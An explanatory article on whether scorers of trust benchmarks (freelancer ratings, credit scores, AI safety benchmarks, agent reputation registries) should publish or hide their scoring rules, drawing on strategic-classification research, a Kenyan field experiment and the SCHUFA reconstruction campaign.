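# Public versus secret scoring rules in trust benchmarks

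## What a trust benchmark contains and what can be hidden

A trust benchmark is a test, or a running record of behaviour, that yields a score meant to show how far others can rely on a person, a firm or an AI system. Shoppers use such scores to pick a seller they have never dealt with, and companies use them to pick a language model. The scorer is the body that designs and runs the benchmark. The scored party is whoever receives the score; where that is an AI model, the model's developer acts for it. The scoring rule is the procedure that turns observations into the score: which indicators count, how much each weighs, where the thresholds lie and how the pieces combine. (Statisticians also speak of "proper scoring rules", formulas for grading probability forecasts. Those are a separate subject.)

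Nobody can observe trustworthiness directly, so a scorer measures proxies, which are things it can count that usually go with trustworthiness, such as the share of jobs a contractor finishes. A scored party can raise its score by becoming more trustworthy, which is improvement, or without becoming more trustworthy, which is gaming. Knowing the rule helps with either, and much of the disagreement over whether scorers should publish their rules is about which of the two people expect publication to lead to.

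### Scores for freelancers, models and agents

Upwork, an online marketplace for freelance work, gives freelancers a Job Success Score, which it describes as a measure of their clients' satisfaction. Upwork's *How is my Job Success Score calculated* gives the core of the rule as successful contract outcomes minus negative ones, divided by all outcomes. Nineteen successful outcomes and one negative one give 90%, which the company calls excellent. It warns that freelancers with scores below 79% may struggle to win new projects.

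Upwork calculates the score over the last 6, 12 and 24 months and displays the best of the three. It counts every 90 days with payment in a long engagement as an extra job, up to a maximum weight of eight. Better-paid jobs also count for more, though Upwork doesn't specify how much more in its guide. The score also uses feedback that the freelancer can't see. Besides leaving public ratings, clients privately tell Upwork why they ended the contract and how likely they are to recommend the freelancer, on a scale from 0 to 10.

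An AI safety benchmark produces its own evidence instead of collecting it from ordinary business. *Benchmarking is Broken* (Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) defines a benchmark as one or more datasets paired with an evaluation metric. In a safety benchmark such as AILuminate, from the industry consortium MLCommons, the dataset is a collection of prompts that invite a chat model to help with something harmful. A person or another model judges each response, and the metric turns the share of unsafe responses into a grade. The prompts are the test items, and they are one of the main things an AI scorer can hide. Upwork has no equivalent, because clients choose the jobs in a freelancer's record.

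AI agents, programs that carry out tasks and make payments for their owners, now have a reputation system too. *ERC-8004*, a standard for the Ethereum blockchain and compatible networks, defines a public registry of feedback on agents and leaves more complex scoring to outside services. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, counted more than 150,000 pieces of feedback on three networks between the launch in January 2026 and mid-May. The registry holds no official score for any agent. Software that reads it chooses which reviewers and labels to include and gets back a plain average. Two marketplaces can therefore rank the same agent differently using the same public feedback, and either can keep its method secret.

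The raw numbers also have no agreed meaning. One version of the specification sets a scale of 0 to 100, but the deployed contracts accept almost any number. Among 19 feedback entries labeled "review" on Ethereum, Xiong and colleagues found a median of 4 and an upper quartile of 86, which suggests that some reviewers used a five-point scale and others a hundred-point one.

### Eight parts, each of them separable

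A trust benchmark has eight parts, and the scorer can publish or withhold each one independently. The table lists them for the freelancer's score and for a typical safety benchmark.

| Part | Upwork's Job Success Score | An AI safety benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Quality to be measured | Client satisfaction | Refusal to help with harm |
| Indicators | Client feedback, reasons contracts ended, long-term relationships | Share of unsafe responses for each kind of hazard |
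| Weights | An extra job for every 90 paid days, up to eight; more for higher earnings | How much each kind of hazard counts |
| Thresholds | 90% for "excellent" | The share of unsafe responses at which the grade drops |
| Test items | None | The prompts |
| Grader | The client | The person or model that judges responses |
| Checks for manipulation | Dropping feedback from suspended or flagged clients | Searching training data for the prompts |
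| Individual results | The outcome of each contract | Each response and the mark it received |

Scorers can leave the quality they measure vague, even though it looks like the easiest part to publish, and readers then make their own assumptions about what the score means. *Design Considerations for Decentralized Reputation Systems* (Champion de Crespigny, Khovratovich and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. A high reputation there may go with being a strong developer, but it more closely tracks a habit of giving useful answers quickly, which is weak evidence that someone can plan a large project. Scorers also need to explain their thresholds, since four stars out of five is excellent on some platforms and poor on others.

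The method of combining indicators can matter as much as the choice of indicators. If a service averages all the feedback in the ERC-8004 registry, one hostile entry can ruin an agent's score. The most-rated agent had 1,552 entries with a mean of 99.9, and Xiong and colleagues calculate that a single entry of about −155,000 would bring the mean down to zero. The median would barely change, even if the attacker knew that the service used it. A scorer can therefore get some of the protection it might seek from secrecy by choosing a more robust rule.

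Checks for manipulation can be separate from the scoring formula. On the same registry, Xiong and colleagues flagged 73.5% of reviewers on Ethereum and 90.6% on Base, another of the three networks, for coordinated behaviour of the kind seen when one operator poses as many. Any service that scores agents from this feedback has to filter reviewers before averaging, and it could publish its full averaging formula without disclosing anything about the filter.

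### Who gets to see what

Disclosure also depends on the audience. The scored party wants to know what the score means for it. An auditor is an outsider who gets access from the scorer to check the benchmark. The public includes everyone who relies on the score, along with competitors and journalists.

Clients on Upwork see a freelancer's score on the profile, but only the freelancer sees the contract-by-contract breakdown, where symbols show what helped and what hurt. Upwork says an exclamation mark means a discrepancy lowered the score, most often because a client's private feedback differed from their public feedback. The freelancer learns that the private feedback was bad but can't see what the client wrote.

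PeerBench, a prototype AI benchmark from Wohnig and colleagues, takes a different approach. Its design is public, including the formulas that weight the tests and average the scores, but the test content stays secret for a time. Reviewers, who act as auditors, see small random portions of a live test in a form that is hard to copy, such as images. The public gets the entire test, with the models' responses and the scoring logs, once the test no longer counts towards new scores.

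In practice these audiences overlap, because the scored party can read whatever the public can. A formula given to thousands of sellers will also not stay private for long, so a large marketplace can show its weights, thresholds and test items to everyone, to auditors alone, or to no one. It can still show each seller her own results and nobody else's.

### Secret rules and rules too complex to follow

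A scoring rule can be public and still be hard to understand. Suppose a scorer releases a neural network with millions of parameters that takes in a seller's whole history and outputs a number. A seller who downloads it has the complete rule, but she can no more explain why she got 80, or what would get her to 85, than if the rule were secret.

People can test a published network even if they can't follow how it works. An auditor can feed in invented sellers and look for errors or bias, and a seller with money and a programmer can try thousands of changes to her record until one raises the score. Neither can do this with a secret rule unless the scorer lets them query it. Complexity is therefore a poor substitute for secrecy if the aim is to stop gaming, because it stops ordinary sellers but only slows determined ones. Disclosure remedies secrecy, but a public rule that nobody can follow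 needs to be simplified or given a usable explanation.

Hidden inputs also make a score obscure. Upwork's score is based on a fraction simple enough to calculate by hand, but a freelancer who knows the formula cannot work out her own score because she cannot see her clients' private answers.

### A marketplace with a three-part formula

Consider an invented online marketplace that scores its sellers for reliability, out of 100, with this rule:

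Score = 50 × (share of jobs completed) + 30 × (mean rating ÷ 5) + 20 × (share of messages answered within an hour)

One seller completes 90% of her jobs, has a mean rating of 4.5 and answers 40% of her messages within an hour. She gets 45 points for completion, 27 for ratings and 8 for messages, for a total of 80. Then she turns on automatic replies that instantly thank every customer who writes. Her share of messages answered within an hour rises to 100% and her score rises to 92, though she is no more reliable than before.

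Completing more jobs would improve her service, but it would raise her score much less than automatic replies would. Going from 90% to 96% adds 3 points, and finishing every job would add only 5. A perfect rating from every customer would add another 3. The automatic replies add 12, more than both together, although messages carry the smallest weight in the formula. A seller looking for a shortcut wants an indicator that has plenty of room to rise and is easy to raise. She hardly needs to know the weights to find one, since a hint that quick replies count would be enough.

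Etsy, a marketplace best known for handmade goods, has done something similar. To qualify for its Star Seller programme, sellers had to answer at least 95% of buyers' first messages within 24 hours, according to the trade news site EcommerceBytes. When sellers worried about taking a day off, a moderator advised them to set up an auto-responder. Etsy's *How to Send Messages to Buyers* confirms that automatic replies count towards the messaging score, within limits. A seller who schedules them weekly must still be available for eight hours a day on at least four days a week. It would be odd to call this cheating, since Etsy's own moderator recommended it, but a response rate is weaker evidence of an attentive seller when software sends the replies.

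Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, make the line between gaming and improvement exact. They compare a person's true quality after she has adapted to a rule with what it would have been otherwise. Write Y for true quality and f for the rule. The improvement that f brings about is

I(f) = E[Y after people respond to f] − E[Y],

where E stands for the average over everyone the rule applies to. If I(f) is above zero, the rule incentivises improvement; if not, they class it as one that incentivises gaming. Their running example is a software company that screens job applicants partly by their contributions to open-source projects. If contributing makes people better engineers, applicants who contribute more in order to get hired really do improve. If skilled engineers simply tend to contribute more, the extra contributions leave everyone's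 skill where it was. Skill and contributions would go together in the company's records either way.

Miller and colleagues prove that designing rules that incentivise improvement is as hard as discovering which features cause quality and which merely accompany it. The marketplace may have found, correctly, that its reliable sellers answer quickly, but that doesn't show that answering quickly makes a seller reliable. The choice of indicator doesn't determine whether sellers improve either, since a seller can raise her completion rate by finishing more of the work she accepts or by turning away difficult jobs.

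Goodhart's law describes the general problem: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) traces the law to a point the economist Charles Goodhart made about monetary policy in 1975, and the popular wording to Strathern (1997).

Goodhart's law covers several mechanisms, and hiding the scoring rule affects only some of them. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four. Automatic replies belong to the adversarial kind, in which someone acts on the measure to serve her own goals. A seller who doesn't know that replies count has less reason to install them. The regressional kind occurs even if no seller knows that the score exists. Any imperfect score is part quality and part noise, so a buyer who picks the top scorer tends to pick someone whose noise happened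 to be positive. The damage also varies. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) separates cases in which pushing up the proxy drives the goal to its minimum from cases in which the proxy stays informative and the goal rises with it.

If the marketplace publishes the formula, the seller will realize within minutes that automatic replies can raise her score. She will also learn that each extra percentage point of completed jobs earns her half a point, more than two extra percentage points of quick replies would. If the marketplace hides the formula, she may not discover either, and if a clerical error caused her 80, she will have a hard time showing it.

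## The argument that secrecy prevents gaming

A marketplace that hides its formula so that sellers won't install automatic replies is relying on an argument with four premises:

1. The score rests on proxies.
2. Scored parties can change the proxies without changing the quality behind them.
3. Knowing the rule makes this cheaper.
4. Hiding the rule keeps that knowledge from them.

Governments and companies often argue that secrecy prevents gaming, but they rarely spell the argument out. *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy* (Cofone and Strandburg, 2019) gives examples from both. The US Internal Revenue Service picks tax returns for audit with a secret formula and won't tell taxpayers their scores, on the theory that evaders would learn how to lower them. Defenders of secret credit scores warn that disclosure would lead borrowers to hide risky behaviour. When the Consumers Union asked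 a group of insurers for their scoring models, the insurers successfully argued that the models were trade secrets and that confidentiality served the public. People who make these arguments rarely estimate how much gaming would result from disclosure, or compare it with what the public would gain from knowing the rule.

People may guess a hidden rule or leak it, but the other three premises are worth testing even assuming secrecy works perfectly.

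### When gaming does harm

Cofone and Strandburg think that scorers overstate the threat of gaming. They argue that disclosure leads to harmful gaming only if the proxy is loosely tied to the quality it stands for, the scored party can alter the proxy and find it worth the effort, and the alteration leads to mistaken decisions.

A proxy can fail in several ways. The marketplace's records may misstate what a seller did, the formula may turn accurate records into a poor prediction, and the thing it predicts may differ from what buyers care about. The scorer chooses what the formula is meant to predict, so sellers can't influence it. Cofone and Strandburg conclude that scorers should generally publish this choice, since doing so doesn't help anyone game the score and lets everyone debate whether the target is right. Sellers can rarely tamper with records that the marketplace collects itself,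 but they can change their own behaviour, and most gaming takes that form.

Changing behaviour to game a rule has drawbacks, which can be serious for the people a scorer wants to catch. Cofone and Strandburg imagine an algorithm that flags airline passengers who pay cash for last-minute tickets, because drug smugglers often do. A smuggler who learns this could book by credit card two weeks ahead. But cash leaves less of a trail, and he may not be able to plan that early, so escaping the algorithm would make his business harder to run.

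The three terms of the marketplace formula perform quite differently on these tests. The share of completed jobs carries half the weight and is close to what a buyer means by reliability. A seller could raise it by paying friends to place sham orders, but if she has finished 90 of 100 jobs, she needs 100 sham orders to reach 95%. If every sham order also brings a five-star rating, her mean rating rises from 4.5 to 4.75, and her score rises by 4 points in total. A newcomer with the same averages over ten jobs needs only ten sham orders for the same gain, so sham orders are a greater risk with new accounts. Automatic replies, by comparison, add 12 points in an afternoon. Turning down difficult jobs is an easier way to raise the completion share than placing sham orders. It could mislead a buyer with a difficult job, but a buyer with a simple job still gets a seller who finishes simple jobs.

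Ratings are a looser proxy, because customers also react to price and friendliness, and a seller can press them for five stars. Publishing the formula would hardly change this, because every seller already knows that ratings count. Cofone and Strandburg point out that asking for a piece of information reveals that the scorer will probably use it.

The share of quick replies meets all three conditions, at least at first. It is weak evidence of reliability, it is very easy to alter, and it misleads buyers while only some sellers use software to reply. The seller with automatic replies scores 92. Suppose a rival completes 96% of her jobs, has a mean rating of 4.8 and answers 40% of her messages within an hour. She scores 84.8, so a buyer who goes by the score picks the less reliable seller. If the rival installs the same software, her score rises to 96.8 and she ranks above the other seller,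 but the reply term then no longer separates the two and the marketplace may as well drop it.

Some sellers who game the reply term even make the score more accurate. A reliable seller loses points if her customers live on the other side of the world and write while she is asleep, and automatic replies restore points she should not have lost. Cofone and Strandburg describe such cases as error correction. They mention job applicants who change their names to get around a screening model that has learned race or gender bias from past hiring, though they admit the idea is controversial.

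For this formula, the argument for secrecy rests mostly on one term worth 20 points. The marketplace could hide that term or remove it, and publish the rest either way.

### An experiment with phone data in Kenya

All of this depends on guesses about what is easy to change. In *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025) used a field experiment in Kenya to measure how hard it is to change behavior and how disclosure affects accuracy. Lenders there offer small loans through phone apps and decide who gets one partly from how applicants use their phones. Regulations kept the researchers from making loans themselves, so they built an app that paid people for using their phones like a certain type of person.

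The 1,557 participants were adults with smartphones who could travel to a research centre in Nairobi. The app recorded more than 1,000 features of phone use, such as calls, texts and battery level, and offered each user a new "challenge" every week. In the first stage, a challenge paid for a single behaviour, for example 12 Kenyan shillings (about 12 US cents) for every incoming call. In other weeks, people got a flat payment and had no incentive to change their behaviour. The researchers compared the two to estimate how hard each behaviour is to change. The number of texts people sent responded 49 times as strongly to payment as the number of people they called during working hours. Outgoing messages were easier to change than incoming ones, and simple counts were easier than measures of variation, such as how much a person's texting differed from day to day.

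In the second stage, the app offered up to 1,000 shillings if its model classed the user as, say, a high earner, married, or above the median on an intelligence test. The researchers had two kinds of rule for each target. The standard kind, fitted with LASSO (a common form of regression that keeps only the more useful predictors), treated people's ordinary behaviour as fixed, while the robust kind allowed for manipulation. The researchers randomly chose which kind each person faced and whether the person could see the rule.

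People who couldn't see the rule learned only the target and the maximum reward. The others also saw what each behaviour was worth, for instance minus 1 shilling for every 10 texts sent, and could move sliders to see how their pay would change. Every rule used at most three behaviours so that it would be readable on a small screen. This gave anyone trying to game the rule about as much help as disclosure can.

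Under the standard rule for income, people earned money for outgoing calls and lost money for outgoing texts. People who saw the rule made roughly 14 more calls a week than usual and sent 18 fewer texts. People who didn't see it made 5 fewer calls and sent about 13 more texts, so both changes went against the rule's incentives. Each of these averages is too noisy to mean much on its own, but the pattern holds over the full set of rules. Average behaviour moved in the rewarded direction in 75.4% of comparisons when people saw the rule, and in only 38.5% when they didn't.

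That is good evidence that knowing the rule makes gaming easier. When people didn't know the rule, they often put effort into changes that lowered their pay. Even when they knew it, they were far from perfect at gaming it. In *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification*, Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt (2021) use the wide spread of their responses to question theoretical models in which everyone reacts to a rule optimally.

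To measure accuracy, the researchers compared what the app paid each person with what it should have paid given the person's actual income, marital status and so on. The table gives the typical error (the root mean squared error) in dollars.

| People and rule | Rule hidden | Rule shown |
|---|---|---|
| All targets, standard rule | 3.78 | 4.64 |
| All targets, robust rule | 3.71 | 4.13 |
| Income only, standard rule | 3.55 | 3.68 |
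| Income only, robust rule | 3.53 | 3.48 |
| People the app had never paid for the same behaviours, standard rule | 5.12 | 4.68 |
| People the app had never paid for the same behaviours, robust rule | 4.41 | 4.11 |

Showing people the standard rules raised the error by 23%, with a margin of about 12 percentage points either way. Compared with keeping a standard rule hidden, publishing a robust rule would raise the error by 9.3%, from $3.78 to $4.13. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020), an earlier version of the paper, put this increase at about 8%. Compared with keeping a robust rule hidden, the increase is about 11%.

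The overall figure covers eight targets, and the effect varied considerably among them. For income alone, disclosure raised the standard rule's error by less than 4%, which could easily be chance. The last two rows of the table, from the online appendix that Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026) issued in August 2026, exclude anyone the app had earlier paid for a behaviour in the rule. Among the remaining people, the error was lower when the rule was shown. The estimate for the hidden standard rule is very imprecise in this group, so this does not show that disclosure helped, but the 23% would be more convincing if it had also appeared in this group.

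The loss may also be smaller in other settings. The researchers chose targets partly because the standard and robust rules differed for them, and they acknowledge that this tends to select targets that are sensitive to manipulation. The phone behaviours in their model were also weak proxies, explaining less than 3% of the variation in income. Making more calls doesn't make anyone richer, so every response to the income rule was gaming, whereas a seller who learns that completed jobs carry half the weight may respond by completing more jobs. The 23% is probably best read as the loss from publishing a simple rule built on weak proxies that people can't improve on honestly.

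### Giving less weight to what is cheap to fake

The robust rules start from a model of how much people will change their behaviour in response to a rule. Suppose that a rule rewards each unit of some behaviour with a weight β, and that shifting the behaviour by d units takes effort worth ½cd², so that each further unit is harder than the last. The person's net gain is βd − ½cd², which is largest at d = β/c. She therefore shifts more when the weight is high and less when the behaviour is hard to change. The robust estimator picks the weights that will fit best after everyone has shifted by β/c, whereas a standard regression picks the weights that best fit behaviour before anyone had a reason to change it.

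If gaming shifted everyone's score by the same amount, the scorer could subtract that amount and lose no information. Gaming does damage because people differ in their ability to do it, so a high score may mean either a good seller or a skilled gamer. In Kenya, a person at the 90th percentile of this ability found it twice as easy to change behaviour as a person at the 10th.

A small invented case shows what the estimator does about this. Say that a seller's reliability is the sum of two unrelated indicators, completed jobs and quick replies, each scaled to have a variance of 1. Nobody can fake completed jobs. Half the sellers can't fake quick replies either, and the other half raise their reply figure by 2b when replies carry a weight of b. Completed jobs should keep their full weight of 1. For replies, the average squared error is

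(1 − b)² + b⁴.

The (1 − b)² term is the information the scorer loses by giving replies less weight than would be right for honest sellers. The b⁴ term is the damage from faking. Sellers who fake gain b × 2b = 2b² points, and the scorer subtracts the average gain of b² from everyone, so fakers score b² too high and the other sellers score b² too low.

A standard regression sets the weight on replies at b = 1, because replies were that informative before anyone faked them, and the error is 1. The obvious remedy is to drop any indicator that people can fake. Here that means setting b = 0, and the error is again 1 because the honest information is discarded along with the faked. The best choice is b ≈ 0.59, which lowers the error to 0.29. The smaller weight gives sellers less reason to fake replies and makes each faked reply count for less.

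The Kenyan rules for income show the same adjustment. The researchers estimated that outgoing calls were about 14 times as costly to change as outgoing texts. The standard rule added 0.625 cents for each call and subtracted 0.395 cents for each outgoing text. The robust rule reduced the weight on calls only slightly, to 0.542 cents, but reduced the weight on outgoing texts much more, to 0.107 cents. It also dropped incoming texts and added evening texts, which are slightly harder to manipulate.

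Many scorers take the simpler approach of refitting the rule whenever people have adapted to the last one. Refitting can cycle between rules without settling. Björkegren and colleagues simulated a case with three behaviours, using numbers that make manipulation matter a great deal. The standard rule had a squared error of 0.25 on the data it was fitted to and about 4,200 once people responded to it. The refitted rule shifted weight to other behaviours, people adapted again, and the error was about 1,490. The next refit returned almost exactly to the original rule. The process still hadn't settled after a thousand rounds, while the robust rule had an error of about 7 from the start.

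A marketplace is unlikely to run a field experiment before setting its weights, but rough cost estimates may be enough. The researchers asked 171 people, from economists to online survey workers, to predict how Kenyans would respond to payments for various behaviours. The predictions correlated only weakly with the measured costs, at 0.30. In simulations, rules built on the predictions still did much better than the standard rule for income, and about as well for intelligence.

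### Welfare scores in Colombia and Indonesia

The payments in Kenya were worth a few dollars a week, but families have far more to gain when governments use scores to decide which households qualify for welfare. Björkegren and colleagues cite a study by Camacho and Conover (2011) of a Colombian programme in which local officials learned the eligibility rule. The manipulation that followed was equivalent to 7% of the National Health and Social Security budget. Camacho and Conover also mention anecdotes of people moving or hiding their assets, and of families borrowing and lending children.

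Colombian officials were not randomly assigned to learn the rule, so the case is weaker evidence about cause than the Kenyan experiment, but the sums involved make it hard to dismiss gaming as a minor problem. The case also qualifies Cofone and Strandburg's view that falsified records are rarely a practical concern because scored parties usually can't access the records. An official who helps fill in the forms does have access, and a household that reports its own belongings only has to leave something out.

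Households can game a formula without seeing it. In Indonesia, Banerjee and colleagues (2018) found that adding a census question about flat-screen televisions led people to under-report owning one by 16% in a follow-up survey. People apparently inferred from the question alone that a television would count against them, so keeping the weights secret would not have prevented the problem.

### The objection that a gameable rule measures the wrong thing

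The mathematician Cathy O'Neil disputes the premise of the argument for secrecy. In *Let them game the model* (2012), a post on her blog mathbabe, she discusses the value-added model, which New York City used to score teachers. She argues that if teachers can raise their scores without teaching better, the model needs to improve, not the teachers. Publishing the model makes this fault easier to see and gives the modellers a reason to fix it, while hiding the model leaves the fault in place.

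O'Neil's argument works well where the scored behaviour is part of the quality being measured. She asks what the worst outcome would be if lenders published their credit models, and suggests that people would learn to pay their bills on time. Cofone and Strandburg use much the same example and don't count it as gaming either, because a borrower who starts paying on time has probably become a better risk.

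Publishing a scoring rule works less well when the rule relies on proxies that are informative only while nobody targets them. One of O'Neil's readers gave the example of a calculus exam. An exam can test only a sample of what students know, and the sample is informative because they had to prepare for everything. If the teacher hands out the problems in advance, students learn those problems and the marks mean much less, even though the exam was sound. O'Neil agreed that telling students the problems would be stupid, but thought they should still know which sections of the book the exam covers.

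Another reader brought up journal rankings based on citations. Some editors raised their journals' positions by adding references to articles in the same journal. The compilers of a ranking can easily filter those citations out because they already have the data, but their other options are worse. Surveying academics in every discipline would be very expensive, and rewarding journals for publishing authors from prestigious universities would give editors a reason to reject everyone else. O'Neil's general answer is that scorers can learn from each round of gaming what to measure next. If employees start arriving on time to raise their scores and then take four-hour lunches, the employer should start measuring lunch breaks. That is reasonable advice for an employer who can see when people go to lunch, but it is less helpful to one who wants to measure effort and has nothing else that is easy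 to count.

The Kenyan results partly support both sides. The same standard rules had a typical error of $3.78 when hidden and $4.64 when shown, so O'Neil is wrong to treat a proxy as equally faulty whether or not the rules are disclosed. But fixing the model, as she recommends, removed 59% of the error that disclosure added. The researchers couldn't remove the rest by picking better proxies from the thousand or so features they recorded, because some of the most predictive ones, such as a phone's average battery level, were also easy to change.

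## What happens when people guess a hidden rule

People learn about a scoring rule even when the scorer hides it, contrary to the last premise of the argument for secrecy. They start with some idea of what counts, and because the scorer has to tell them their scores, they can learn a little more by comparing scores with friends. Secrecy therefore tends to leave people with a rough guess, which under some conditions reduces a score's accuracy more than full knowledge would.

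### A campaign to reconstruct a secret credit score

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, says it holds data on about 68 million people, which is nearly every adult in the country. For years it kept its scoring formula secret. The German news site Basic Thinking (2022) reported that the official reason was to prevent manipulation.

In early 2018 the campaign groups Open Knowledge Foundation Germany and AlgorithmWatch tried to work out SCHUFA's credit-scoring formula from its results. AlgorithmWatch's *OpenSCHUFA* describes a plan in which volunteers would request their free credit records from SCHUFA, wait some weeks for them to arrive by post, and upload them with demographic details. The campaigners hoped to raise €50,000 from the public to pay for software and data analysts.

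After ten months, people had sent SCHUFA more than 30,000 requests, but only about 3,000 records had reached the campaign. The first results, which the Open Knowledge Foundation (2018) published that November, suggested that age, sex and frequent house moves affected the score, and that young men often did worse. The analysts couldn't tell how much each factor counted or whether SCHUFA combined them. They also had more than one formula to find, since SCHUFA was issuing several versions of the same score. After the EU's new data protection law took effect in May 2018, SCHUFA sent people much less data, and the campaign couldn't use it.

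So a scoring rule can stay secret even when people try hard to uncover it, at least if the scorer controls how much data they get back. But anyone who read the results learned that moving house probably lowers the score, and could act on that without knowing by how much.

### A public rule that allows for gaming

People who know the rule exactly are a useful starting point for working out how such partial knowledge affects accuracy. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) describes a two-player game. The scorer moves first and commits to a rule that passes or fails every possible record. The scored party sees the rule and may change her record, at some cost, before the scorer applies it. Passing is worth 1 to her and failing −1, so turning a fail into a pass gains her 2. She makes the lowest-cost change that gets her a pass if it costs less than 2, and otherwise leaves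 her record alone. The scorer wants as many people as possible to get the result their original records deserved, so every change in this model counts as gaming rather than improvement.

Hardt and colleagues give the example of a school that notices that pupils from homes with many books do well. If the school admits children on that basis, parents can buy books that nobody reads, and the cost of gaming is the price of those books. For costs of roughly this form, where each record has a price that doesn't depend on how a person got there, they give an efficient method for learning a rule that is almost as accurate as any public rule can be. For costs in general, they prove that even getting close to the best rule is NP-hard. They also tried the method on spam from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, where it beat a standard classifier even when spammers gamed only a little and the assumed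 costs were partly wrong.

A scoring rule can be designed to account for gaming. Suppose that quality follows a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and that people at or above 0 deserve to pass. Anyone can make their quality look higher than it is, but is willing to raise it by at most 2. If the scorer publishes a threshold of 0, everyone between −2 and 0 moves up to it, and 48% of the population passes without deserving to. If the scorer publishes a threshold of 2 instead, everyone at or above 0 passes and no one else does.

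This accuracy burdens the deserving. Everyone who starts between 0 and 2 has to give up some of the gain from passing to reach the threshold, on average 1.28 out of 2.

Hardt and colleagues call secrecy "not a robust solution" to gaming, because information about a rule can leak and outsiders can often infer it from the results. They hoped to find public rules that do about as well as secret ones, but acknowledged that secrecy might sometimes be necessary. Their model doesn't cover people who infer a secret rule imperfectly.

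### The damage from a guess that is slightly off

*Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) studies people who have to guess the scoring rule. Each person sees the records and results of some other people, guesses the rule from them, and responds as if the guess were correct. The scorer still uses a rule designed for people who know it.

Suppose the threshold is again 2, but it is hidden and everyone guesses 1.9. People below 1.9 who can reach it move up to exactly 1.9, because going further would take more effort and, as far as they know, gain them nothing. People between 1.9 and 2 think they have already passed and stay where they are. Every deserving person between 0 and 2 therefore fails, which is about 48% of the population and 95% of those who deserve to pass.

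Guessing too high does much less damage. If everyone guesses 2.1, people at 0.1 or above can reach it, so they pass. Only people between 0 and 0.1, about 4% of the population, fail, because they think passing isn't worth the effort.

Ghalme and colleagues define the price of opacity as the error rate when people respond to a guess minus the error rate when they respond to the rule itself. Writing f for the rule and f̂ for the guess, it is

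err(f, f̂) − err(f, f).

In the example the second term is zero, so the price is 48 percentage points for the low guess and 4 for the high one. The people whose result depends on whether the rule is hidden are called the enlargement set. For the low guess, this is everyone between 0 and 2. The name fits because the set is much larger than the group on whom the rule and the guess disagree before anyone moves. That group, the people between 1.9 and 2, is only 0.6% of the population. Gaming makes it about 80 times larger, because many people move to where the guess is wrong.

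Everyone in the enlargement set fails because the rule is hidden and would pass if it were public. Hiding a given rule can't turn a fail into a pass, because anyone who passes a hidden rule either already had a good enough record or found a change she was willing and able to make, and she could have done the same if the rule were public. Whether hiding the rule is good or bad therefore depends on whether the people it causes to fail deserved to pass.

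This leads to a simple test for when hiding a rule must do harm, which is the second theorem in the paper. The price of opacity is above zero whenever

P(E) > 2 err(f*, f*) + 2ε.

P(E) is the share of the population in the enlargement set, err(f*, f*) is the error rate of the best possible public rule, and ε is how much worse the scorer's own rule does in public. The right-hand side is twice the error rate of the scorer's rule when it is public. Suppose this rate is 5% and hiding the rule changes the result for 12% of people. At most 5% of the population can be undeserving people who used to pass, because each of them was an error under the public rule. The other 7% or more must be deserving people who now fail, so the error rate has gone up. The condition is sufficient but not necessary. Hiding a rule can do harm even when it affects far fewer people.

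Better guesses don't always solve the problem. Ghalme and colleagues simulated people who learn the threshold from a sample of results, and quality again followed a bell curve. The loss from secrecy was about 50 points when people saw a handful of results. It levelled off at about 30 once they saw 100 or so, even though their guesses were nearly perfect. More results bring the guess closer to the threshold, but it can still fall on the wrong side. In a similar simulation, the loss was about 35 points roughly half of the time and zero otherwise.

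### Loan applicants who learn from their friends

Ghalme and colleagues ran a test on 20,222 real loan requests from Prosper, an American site where individuals lend to each other. They used six features of each request, such as the applicant's available credit and the length of her credit history. They simulated how each applicant would respond by changing her record. They counted an applicant as qualified if Prosper had given her a grade of B or better, regardless of whether she repaid.

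The rule was roughly 84% accurate when the simulated applicants knew it, about the same as an ordinary rule when people change nothing. Accuracy was about 9 percentage points lower when applicants had to guess the rule from a few results, and still about 4 points lower when each had 4,096 results, more than anyone could collect by asking around. With 1,024 results, most applicants who changed their records did so in the right direction, but many stopped just short of the threshold.

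Hiding the rule harmed qualified applicants more than these overall figures indicate. When people saw few results, about half of the qualified applicants failed under the hidden rule but would have passed under the public one. The overall harm is smaller partly because hiding the rule also stopped some unqualified applicants from passing by gaming it.

Applicants who see fewer results make worse guesses, so secrecy is hardest on people with few connections. Prosper once ran a social network, and researchers used it to work out what applicants could have learned from friends and friends of friends. One applicant would have passed without changing her record, but all but one of her contacts had failed, so she misjudged the rule, changed her record and failed too. Another made unnecessary changes because most of the people around her had failed. These are individual cases in a simulation, and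 the evidence for the general pattern comes from varying how many results people see.

When the scoring rule is secret, a firm that can pay a consultant who has seen thousands of results will guess it more accurately than a newcomer who knows two other sellers. Making the rule public removes the newcomer's disadvantage in guessing.

### When hiding the rule is better

The price of opacity can also be negative. In the bell-curve example, the scorer set the threshold at 2 because it expected people to move up. Many scorers don't allow for such movement and fit their rules to people's ordinary behaviour, which here means a threshold of 0. The table gives the share of the population each threshold misjudges.

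| What people believe | Threshold of 0 | Threshold of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| The true threshold | 48% | 0% |
| 0.1 below the true threshold | 0% | 48% |
| 0.1 above the true threshold | 47% | 4% |
| Nothing, so they stay put | 0% | 48% |

With a threshold of 0, publishing the rule is the worst choice in the table. If people guess −0.1, the undeserving stop just short of the threshold and correctly fail. A scorer that has never allowed for gaming can't expect to gain by publishing its rule without redesigning it first. Even a redesign may not be enough. In the Kenyan experiment, hiding the rule lowered the error even for rules that allowed for manipulation. Ghalme and colleagues also found a case, with two overlapping bell curves, in which hiding the rule produced much less error than publishing it, however many results people saw.

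The last row of the table is the situation that defenders of secrecy have in mind. In *Price of Transparency in Strategic Machine Learning*, Akyol, Langbort and Başar (2016) measure the opposite quantity, the scorer's cost with a public rule divided by its cost with a hidden one. They assume that people can't game a rule they don't know. A threshold of 0 is then ideal, because it sorts everyone correctly and nobody spends anything on gaming. The two measures lead to different conclusions largely because they rest on different assumptions about what people do when the rule is hidden.

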